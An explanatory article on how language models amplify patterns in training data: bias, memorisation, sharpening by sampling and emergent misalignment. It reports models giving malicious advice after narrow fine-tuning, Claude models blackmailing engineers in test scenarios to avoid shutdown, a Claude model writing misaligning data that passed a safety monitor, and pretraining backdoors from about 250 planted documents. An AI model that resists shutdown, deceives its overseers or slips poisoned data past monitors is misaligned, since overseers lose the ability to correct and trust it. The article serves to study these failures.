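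These subnetworks persisted to the end of training, long after the full models had moved away from word-pair predictions. Their existence doesn't prove much, because Chang and Bergen found weaker versions in untrained networks too. Removing such a subnetwork badly damaged the trained model's predictions, which is stronger evidence. Later learning therefore seems to build on word-pair predictions and adjust them to the context. Where the adjustment is weak, as it might be for Maria, the more general pattern should have more influence on the prediction.

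### Falling back on the average

Rare cases raise a related problem, because a model that has seen only a few examples of something must rely partly on similar things. Statisticians often handle this by mixing the observed share with an overall average. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. Let n be the number of times the corpus mentions an occupation, s the share of women in those mentions, m the average share of women across the corpus, and k the weight the learner gives that average, counted in mentions. The estimate is

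(n × s + k × m) / (n + k)

Suppose the corpus average is 30% women and the learner gives it a weight of 50 mentions.

| Women in 50 mentions of the occupation | Calculation | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (30 + 15) / 100 | 45% |
| 10% | (5 + 15) / 100 | 20% |

The same cause makes a mostly female occupation appear mostly male, which strengthens the male default, and makes an almost entirely male occupation appear less so, which weakens a stereotype. With 5,000 mentions of each occupation instead of 50, the estimated shares of women would be 59.7% and 10.2%, so almost all of the distortion affects rarely mentioned occupations.

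Mixing in the average reduces the typical error if most occupations are close to it, because a share of 60% in 50 mentions is uncertain by about 7 points either way. But a weight of 50 makes sense only if occupations typically differ from the average by about 6 points. Real occupations differ much more, so a well-tuned learner would give the average less weight, and the distortion would be smaller than in the table.

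Limited capacity can have a similar effect in neural networks, although they don't calculate this formula. A model uses the same parameters for many occupations, and errors on rare phrases add little to the average loss. Learning an exception for one occupation may therefore use capacity that would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

This kind of fallback doesn't by itself explain the apparent shortfall of women that Thaler and colleagues measured in OLMo 7B's output. If a model moved every occupation's share of women the same fraction of the way towards the average across occupations, that average would stay the same. To lower it, the model would have to fall back on a share below the average, such as one based on the overall frequency of "he" in the corpus. Thaler and colleagues didn't test for this.

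### When the group is easier to recognise than the task

How easily a model can recognise a pattern also matters. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied this with image classifiers. They took photographs from 100 categories, labelled a random half of the categories "positive" and the rest "negative", and trained networks to tell the two apart. To create two artificial groups, they inverted the colours of some images and left the others unchanged.

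In one set of runs, Hall and colleagues inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. A network could therefore get 80% of the answers right just by checking whether an image was inverted, which is much easier than learning which objects count as positive. They measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's score for the effect of the group on the predicted class.

Amplification was strongest early in training. The networks quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern, such as normal positive ones, but misclassified most of the exceptions. Amplification declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end.

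To check that the easy cue was responsible, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network classified images as inverted or not and the objects defined the groups. Early in training, its predictions were less biased than the data. The researchers then blended pairs of images, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks weakened the bias when the group image was hard to see, and amplified it only when the group image was clearly more visible than the class image.

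Amplification was also higher in networks with very little or very high capacity than in those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks depend on the easy cue because they can't learn the hard one, while large ones learn both and use the group to make their predictions more confident. Amplification was only weakly linked to overconfidence, which means being right less often than the stated confidence implies. The two rose together among larger networks, but amplification fell as overconfidence rose among smaller ones. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding data reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very small training sets, probably because the networks hadn't learned the real pattern.

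The sizes of these effects don't carry over directly to generative models. Like the photo-labelling software that Zhao and colleagues tested, these classifiers must give one answer for each image, which exaggerates a majority when the image leaves the answer uncertain. A generative model sampled exactly according to its own probabilities doesn't add this exaggeration.

The tendency to learn easy cues first is more likely to carry over to language models, since they also learn short patterns before long ones. In text, a pronoun or first name is a short, common cue to someone's group, while evidence of their abilities may be spread over several pages. But Hall and colleagues tested only classifiers with two classes and two groups, and they list language modelling among the areas that need further work.

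Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out the same limit in *Position* and describe an unsolved practical problem. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. Matching the training data to those proportions is not enough, and no current training method reliably produces them in the generated images.

### A theory about unequal errors

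*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* sounds as though it would supply the missing link between training data and output, but it explains a different quantity. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, ask whether training one model on two groups makes the difference in their error rates larger than it would be with a separate model for each. Write R₁(f) and R₂(f) for the expected squared errors of a shared model f on the two groups, and f₁ and f₂ for the separate models. The measure of amplification is

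|R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

A value above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap, and a value below 1 means that it narrowed it.

The theory covers ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. To imitate neural networks of different sizes, Subramonian and colleagues pass the data through a random projection, which lets them vary the number of parameters. They assume that each group's features follow a normal distribution, that a linear rule plus random noise produces the correct answers, and that the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow without limit while their ratios stay fixed.

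The paper's main theorem splits each group's error under the shared model into two parts, R(f) ≈ B + V. B is the systematic error, which would remain even without noise in the training answers. V is the extra error from fitting that noise. Noise from either group can raise V for both groups, because they share a model. The theorem gives exact formulas for B and V in terms of the ratios, the penalty, the group sizes, and how the features vary in each group.

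Amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size and no misleading feature links group to answer. Differences in how the groups' features vary and in the rule that connects features to answers are enough. In simulations with a weak penalty, models with more parameters than examples mostly widened the gap between groups, while those with fewer mostly narrowed it. In a test with real neural networks, handwritten digits were coloured red or green, and 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones were given wrong labels. Separate networks for each colour had very different error rates, but a shared network did about equally well on both because what it learned from red digits also helped with green ones.

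The theory describes a model's errors, not how often it gives each label, so it can't predict how often a language model will write "he" after "surgeon". A model could make the same average error for men and women and still show too few female surgeons. The two measures can also suggest different remedies. In the theory, stopping early keeps the ratio close to 1, and large models amplify more with longer training. Hall and colleagues, who looked at how often a model gives each label, found the strongest amplification early on. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different measures, but they do mean that neither stopping early nor training for longer will reduce amplification in every case.

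### Why copied text comes back so often

A passage that appears many times in a corpus gives the model many chances to learn it word for word. A model that matched its data would generate a passage with ten copies ten times as often as a passage with one. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated the passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often on average. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then counted how often passages from the training data, usually 100 characters long, appeared in it word for word.

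A passage with 10 copies in the corpus appeared 1,000 times as often in the models' output as a passage with one copy, so the models exaggerated the difference between them a hundredfold. But when Kandpal and colleagues scaled their counts to an amount of output equal in size to the training data, even passages with many copies appeared far less often than in the corpus, and those with one copy almost never appeared.

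Part of the reason may be that an exact copy requires every token to be right. If a 100-character passage has about 25 tokens, raising the probability of each by 32% makes the whole passage about 1,000 times more likely. A modest improvement in how well the model predicts a passage can therefore make it reproduce that passage word for word far more often. The effect on the views the model expresses could be much smaller, because most statements of a view are not exact copies.

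The pattern held across model sizes and sampling methods, including sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities. Larger models copied more at every level of repetition. Doubling the number of passes through the training data roughly tripled copying, regardless of how many times a passage appeared in the data.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, confirmed the role of repetition in a controlled experiment. They inserted randomly chosen texts into a corpus up to 256 times and trained models with one and eight billion parameters on it. Because chance decided which texts appeared and how often, differences in memorisation must come from the repetition and not from some texts being simpler. Three other things also mattered:

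- **Corpus size.** The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so what counts is how common a text is relative to everything else.
- **Timing.** Models that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while those that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than usual.
- **Model size.** The larger model memorised texts from fewer copies.

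A single copy of some test questions in the training data measurably improved a model's answers to them. This is compatible with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models almost never reproduce unique passages, because choosing a correct answer requires much less memorisation than reproducing a text.

A text's simplicity also affects how likely a model is to memorise it. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) finds that, at moderate levels of repetition, sufficiently large models are less likely to memorise structurally complex passages, but it reports the reverse in small models. If the large-model result holds for current models, a short slogan would be easier to memorise than a careful rebuttal with the same number of copies.

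Repetition also affects how well a model predicts other text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) made repeated documents 10% of the training tokens and varied how many times each one appeared. Repetition harmed performance on new text most at an intermediate number of repeats, and less when many documents were repeated a few times or a tiny set was repeated thousands of times. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst point was about 155 repeats, where it performed only as well as a model trained without repetition using two thirds of the computing power. They also found a similar peak in damage in a simple linear regression, which suggests that the peak comes from a trade-off between memorising the repeated examples and learning general patterns.

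Developers reduce repetition by deduplication, in which software finds repeated material and keeps one copy. Checking only for repeated whole pages misses a lot, because quotations and advertisements appear on many different pages. Kandpal and colleagues examined two widely used corpora that had already gone through basic deduplication, and each still contained millions of 400-character passages with ten or more copies. They found that models trained on one of these corpora with the repeated passages removed produced about a twentieth as much copied text as models trained on it with the passages left in.

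Removing exact copies still leaves near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured memorisation by how well a test could tell whether a passage had been in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 after one exact copy, 0.90 after ten, and still 0.68 with near-copies in which roughly a third of the tokens had been replaced.

Rewording every copy doesn't prevent learning either. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. When given only a person's name, the larger model did better after many paraphrases than after the same number of exact copies. Deduplication can therefore cut a hoax pasted across thousands of sites down to a single copy, but it does much less about a falsehood that thousands of people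 have put in their own words. It also leaves most stereotypes in place, because the sentences that express them, such as those in which the surgeon is a man, mostly differ in wording.

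## How a little harmful data can change behaviour broadly

A model can amplify a pattern by extending it to situations where it never appeared in the training data, as well as by producing it more often (for example, writing "he" after "surgeon"). After training on unsafe computer code, for instance, a chatbot may advise a user who needs money to rob a bank. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad answer leads a model to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions.

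### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version of the study published in *Nature*, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had selected the questions, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

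Fine-tuning of any kind might have caused the change, so the experiment needs a comparison with harmless data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides one. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write both secure and insecure answers to the same programming requests. It also wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers in any of these fields became broadly misaligned, while models fine-tuned on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training showed much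 the same effect as the standard one, which suggests that the effect is more than a loss of safety training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same contrast in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security, and used good answers from the same fields as a control. After training on the harmful set, 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the field. After training on the good set, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

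Those 240 answers come from only eight questions, and another language model grades them against fixed cut-offs. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this standard test is unrealistic and sensitive to such choices. The grading seems sound, since the grader agreed with two human readers 91% and 93% of the time in a separate study with the same set-up. The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies from question to question, so a different eight could give a quite different average.

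### Why the loss doesn't prevent it

Most of these experiments used the same next-token loss as pretraining, applied to a small set of chosen examples. That loss penalises exaggeration only on the examples in the training data. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent can have the same loss on a set of programming tasks as one that writes insecure code and also praises slavery. The programming data therefore don't determine how the model will answer a question about philosophy, which depends on how the parameter changes from training on code affect its other answers.

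Wang and colleagues propose that a little harmful data can change behaviour broadly by changing the model's character. A base model learns to predict the words of doctors, trolls, honest engineers and fictional villains, and so learns which kinds of behaviour tend to go together. When fine-tuning trains the model to write insecure code, one way to lower the loss is to strengthen a general trait that makes such code more likely, such as malice. In the corpus, malice also tends to appear with threats, fraud and cruelty, so these become more likely too.

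A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why this could happen quickly. Suppose a model treats every answer as written by either a careful character (99% probability) or a malicious one (1%). The careful character writes insecure code 5% of the time and the malicious one 80%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 80/5, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the probability of malice rises to 14% after one example, 72% after two and 98% after three.

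Neural networks don't keep a tally like this, and the real experiments used thousands of examples. The calculation also leaves out a third character that would fit the data just as well, a decent assistant that writes sloppy code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time but gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time, so it seems to have learned something between this character and a misaligned one.

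### Evidence for a general trait

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for such a trait inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks down the model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they assumed that the important features form during pretraining. They then ranked its 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on bad answers. Finally, they artificially strengthened the top 1,000 one at a time and kept the ten that had the most effect on misalignment.

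The strongest of the ten, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to lines from morally dubious characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, such as joke articles full of terrible advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly.

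Experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad advice. The model received only a score for each of its own answers, with no bad text to imitate, but it still became misaligned in several fields. A score carries so little information that the model probably already had most of what it needed to behave this way. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

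Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models, but they fit the explanation less closely. Of 126 features that looked relevant, 25 caused misalignment when strengthened. One of them, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random had almost no effect. But the features that fine-tuning strengthened most were not the ones that affected behaviour most. In two of the models, weakening the feature that was most effective at causing misalignment didn't reliably remove the misalignment. Several bad traits may be involved, and fine-tuning may strengthen different ones depending on the data.

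*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, by Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), tests the idea without relying on features or their labels. The team set a small number of parameters to zero before fine-tuning. The models could still learn the narrow bad behaviour, but were less misaligned on other subjects. In most cases, zeroing parameters identified using one subject also reduced the spread of misalignment from another. This means that something shared across several subjects in the model contributes to the effect, though "persona" may not be the right word for it.

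### How much bad data it takes and how well it washes out

Wang and colleagues also trained models on sets of 6,000 answers, some correct and some incorrect. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the model's answers to the test questions had not yet changed. In this kind of training, the effect depends on the share of bad examples, and a few among thousands of good ones did not visibly change the model's behaviour.

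The damage also looked easy to repair. The team took the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the share to 0.5%.

Later work suggests that such repairs may be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It then passed the standard test, with 0.1% of its answers misaligned. But when they added instructions that set up a programming context, it still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The further training had narrowed the conditions under which the model misbehaved, so a test outside those conditions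 could miss the problem.

### Whether ordinary text does the same

Vetter and colleagues point out that every fine-tuning dataset known to cause emergent misalignment came from a language model, which matters for web data. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people, and saw broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or when training had made its answers slightly incoherent.

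To find natural text that might have the effect, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages from Olmo 3's training mix by how strongly each page activated the harmful features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The team turned the best candidates into two sets of training examples. For one set, they cleaned up the human-written text and added a matching user request. For the other, they had a language model write a new request and answer on the same theme. The two sets produced different results in Gemma 3 27B.

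| Material for fine-tuning | Highest share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers written by a model | 35.0% |
| Answers written by a model from the selected pages | 10.4% |
| Answers written by a model from random pages | 4.0% |
| The selected pages themselves, cleaned up | 4.6% |

The figure for the human-written pages is weaker evidence than it looks, because 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. The subject of the pages clearly matters, since answers based on the selected pages did more than twice as much damage as those based on random ones. But the subject isn't enough on its own. The data also needs the form of a chatbot's answer, or perhaps some quality of model-written prose, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data may lead the model to associate the role of assistant with a villain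 it already knows, without teaching it anything new about villains.

All of this concerns text given to a finished chat model at the end of its training. A web page that would have little effect at that stage could still have helped to form the villain character during pretraining.

### What a corpus contains about AI

Testing how pretraining data affects a model's behaviour requires training models from scratch on different corpora, which is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* for text about the behaviour of AI systems. Web text contains a lot of fiction and commentary in which AI deceives people or seizes power. A model that learns from this text how AIs behave, and then learns that it is an AI, might behave the same way. The paper calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

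The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For the third and fourth, the team added model-written documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the data. These included mock news articles, research papers and science fiction, and showed AIs making harmful choices in the third model's data and good choices in the fourth's.

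The test had 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI with its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The team kept the rest apart to see whether any effect would carry over. These are the rates at which the base models chose the harmful action:

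| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, whereas the small effect of adding bad ones did not. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the harmful action 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% may partly reflect confusion about the questions rather than a leaning towards harm. Removing text about AI lowered the rate in both columns, which is the best evidence here that ordinary web text makes models worse. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so it's unclear which was responsible.

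The team then gave all four models the same post-training, based on the recipe for Olmo 3 but without reinforcement learning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model trained with added good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained with added bad examples chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added bad examples only late in training, however, the increase in harmful choices lasted.

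The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The team trained each model only once, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the tests had them choose between two written options rather than act. The safety examples in the post-training data dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests rather than AIs that seek power, so more targeted examples might have narrowed the gap. The good examples also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment in the team's tests.

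None of these rates establishes that the models amplified a harmful pattern in the web text, because nobody counted how often AIs in that text choose the harmful action when they face such a choice.

Anthropic gives a similar account of its commercial Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so that in an unfamiliar setting where it could take actions, the model behaved as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to behave. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to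 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail.

This shows that a model's expectations about AI affect what it does. It is weaker evidence about where those expectations came from, because good stories might help whatever caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction is the most likely source. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, quotes Anthropic as saying it believes the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", and suggests that critics might ask why the company doesn't take responsibility itself. Blaming the text is compatible with holding the company responsible, because Anthropic chose both the corpus and the safety training that failed to correct for it.

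### Harmful data that looks harmless

If bad behaviour can spread from one subject to another, checking training examples for bad content may not be enough. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when no example is obviously harmful. Its method compares the directions in which examples would push the model's parameters. Examples of insecure code often push in similar directions to examples of unrelated harmful behaviour. This similarity identified the insecure code examples with a score of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance. The method also flagged some unremarkable material as possibly harmful, including records of software tools that had failed to run, which a filter for toxic words would generally miss.

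Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, set out to find such gaps. At Anthropic, they instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a safety monitor similar to those the company uses. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The result shows that harmless-looking data can misalign a model, and that another model can find such data by trial and error. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the test was deliberately one-sided and the monitor is only one of several defences.

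Clean data can even make a hidden effect stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) examines backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue. Some sets of planted examples had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest at an intermediate mix and almost absent when the examples were all clean or all planted. The clean examples probably help by providing a contrast. If every example shows the odd behaviour, the model can learn it as part of the task in general, but if only those with the cue show it, the cue predicts the behaviour. In the mixtures of good and bad advice that Wang and colleagues tested, no cue separated the two, and correct answers diluted the effect.

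### How many documents it takes

A few planted documents can change a model's behaviour even in pretraining, where the corpus is millions of times larger than a fine-tuning set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 result from researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, who found that about 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor during pretraining, regardless of the size of the model or the corpus. If that held for the 9.7 billion web pages left after deduplication for Olmo 3, poisoning one page in 39 million would be enough.

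Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that a fixed number of copies of a text had less effect on memorisation when the corpus was larger. The results needn't conflict, because linking a cue to a simple response takes much less learning than reproducing a passage word for word.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a narrow behaviour with a cue that hardly occurs elsewhere, so the rest of the corpus contains almost nothing to contradict it. For a stereotype, the corpus contains many other relevant examples. If it mentioned a surgeon's gender a million times, and 70% of those mentions were male, 250 more male mentions would raise the share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Natural harmful text is also far more varied than a planted set, and nobody wrote it to teach a model one response. Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents. If any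 250 of them could determine a model's general behaviour, no model trained on such a corpus would be usable.

Planted text must also survive the cleaning of the corpus. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on public web pages, to avoid posting on real sites, and estimated that a comment on a random page from Common Crawl would have a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. That is low, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. The filters did little to single out planted comments because they evaluate an article and the comments beneath it as one page.

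To see whether such text would matter, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora that contained small amounts of text favouring one company over a rival. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement that favoured that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. These are the results for the largest model:

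| Share of planted text in pretraining | Base model | After fine-tuning on clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Planting a hundred times as much text less than doubled the effect on the base model. This fits the idea that a small amount of text can have a large effect when little else in the corpus addresses the same question. But ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and removed more of it in larger models. About 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest.

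## How sampling exaggerates what a model has learned

A model that has learned its training data perfectly can still produce exaggerated output. The model only supplies probabilities, which other software turns into a word or a picture. The usual methods tend to move probability from less likely outcomes to the most likely ones, which researchers call sharpening.

### How software picks the next word

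The simplest sampling method draws each token with the probability the model gives it, which leaves the model's proportions unchanged. Developers often avoid this method because models spread a little probability over thousands of unsuitable tokens. If those tokens have a combined probability of only 2% at each step, a passage of 100 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one, which can spoil the text that follows.

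Temperature reduces this risk by raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The new probability of token i is

p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, a lower one widens the relative gaps between them, and a higher one narrows those gaps. With only two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. In the surgeon example, where the model assigns 70% to "he" and 30% to "she", the odds of "he" are 7 to 3. At T = 0.5 they become 49 to 9, which raises the probability of "he" to 84%.

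Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both discard the other tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, and temperature sampling approaches greedy choice as T nears zero.

The table shows how often the likelier of two options appears under each method, for three different starting probabilities.

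| Method | Starting at 55% | Starting at 70% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (T = 1) | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| T = 0.7 | 57% | 77% | 98.5% |
| T = 0.5 | 60% | 84% | 99.7% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 55% | 70% | 100% |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Low temperatures reduce rare exceptions the most. At T = 0.5, an exception that should appear 30% of the time loses about half its share, while one that should appear 5% of the time loses more than nine tenths. Top-p works more like a cut-off. With p = 0.9, it leaves a 70/30 split unchanged but removes the exception entirely once the likelier option reaches 90%. In real text, many other words compete for the same place, so the cut-off is rarely this clear.

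All of these methods go by probability alone, so they favour a popular answer whether or not it is right. Suppose 55% of the writers in a corpus who discuss cracking your knuckles claim that it causes arthritis, and the other 45% correctly deny it. A model that matched this split and sampled from it without adjustment would repeat the myth 55% of the time, but with greedy choice it would repeat the myth every time. If the correct answer had the 55%, greedy choice would remove the myth completely, which is a good reason to use low temperatures for factual questions. Either way, the person asking sees one confident answer and can't tell whether the corpus was divided or unanimous.

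A myth can be the most probable single answer even when most writers give the correct one. Suppose 40% of writers repeat the myth in the same words, while the other 60% are split evenly among three wordings of the correct answer. But software chooses one token at a time, so if all three correct wordings begin with "No" and the myth doesn't, picking the most probable token at each step would produce a correct answer.

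These calculations cover a single choice with known probabilities, and sampling can have a smaller effect on real text. For example, Thaler and colleagues found that changing the sampling setting barely affected the shortage of women in OLMo 7B's output.

### Popular falsehoods and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of popular falsehoods in language models, used greedy choice. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions were written to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training data. A model that is better at its training task should answer such questions less truthfully.

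Lin and colleagues graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as true if it made no false claim, so "I have no comment" counted as true, though uninformative. A person who answered 250 of the questions gave true answers to 94% of them. The table shows the results for four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI base model from 2020.

| Parameters | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
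| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

Larger models gave fewer true answers, the opposite of the trend on most tests. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. As in this example, informative but false answers mostly replaced answers that said too little to be false. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

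Lin and colleagues also chose the questions in a way that put the largest model at a disadvantage. They tried out candidate questions on it and dropped those it consistently got right, which produced 437 of the 817 questions. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. On these 380, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the second largest, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. The overall trend doesn't depend on this selection, though. The share of true answers also fell, from 44% at the smallest size to 27% at the largest, in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a related series of open models that weren't used to choose the questions.

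To check whether the form of the questions was confusing the models, Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each to make an ordinary question. GPT-3 answered "flying" when asked "What can broomsticks be used for?", but it answered correctly when "broomsticks" was changed to "mops". Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions, so the misconceptions seem to have caused the wrong answers.

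Greedy decoding can't fully explain why larger models did worse. They still did worse when Lin and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and used an automatic grader instead of people. The same happened when the researchers skipped sampling and compared the probabilities that each model gave to prepared true and false answers. The models' probabilities therefore already favoured the misconceptions. Nobody counted how often each misconception appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether the models exaggerated them.

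The largest model's share of true answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. An instruction to answer literally and avoid common myths raised it from 20% to 58%. Most of the gain came from answers like "I have no comment", since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. A prompt that imitated a conspiracy theorist lowered the share of true answers to 12.5%.

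Newer models no longer show the downward trend. In Lin and colleagues' later results, several models already improved again at the largest sizes, including a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences and a model trained on more carefully filtered data. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that scores seem to rise with size even among base models. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training improves scores much further.

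*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) offers some evidence that the effect of size on truthfulness reverses among base models. In most of the 16 model families compared, truthfulness scores fell with size among small models and rose with size among larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and some families trained on carefully selected data showed no fall. Larger models may be better at learning which contexts call for a superstition and which call for a correction, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

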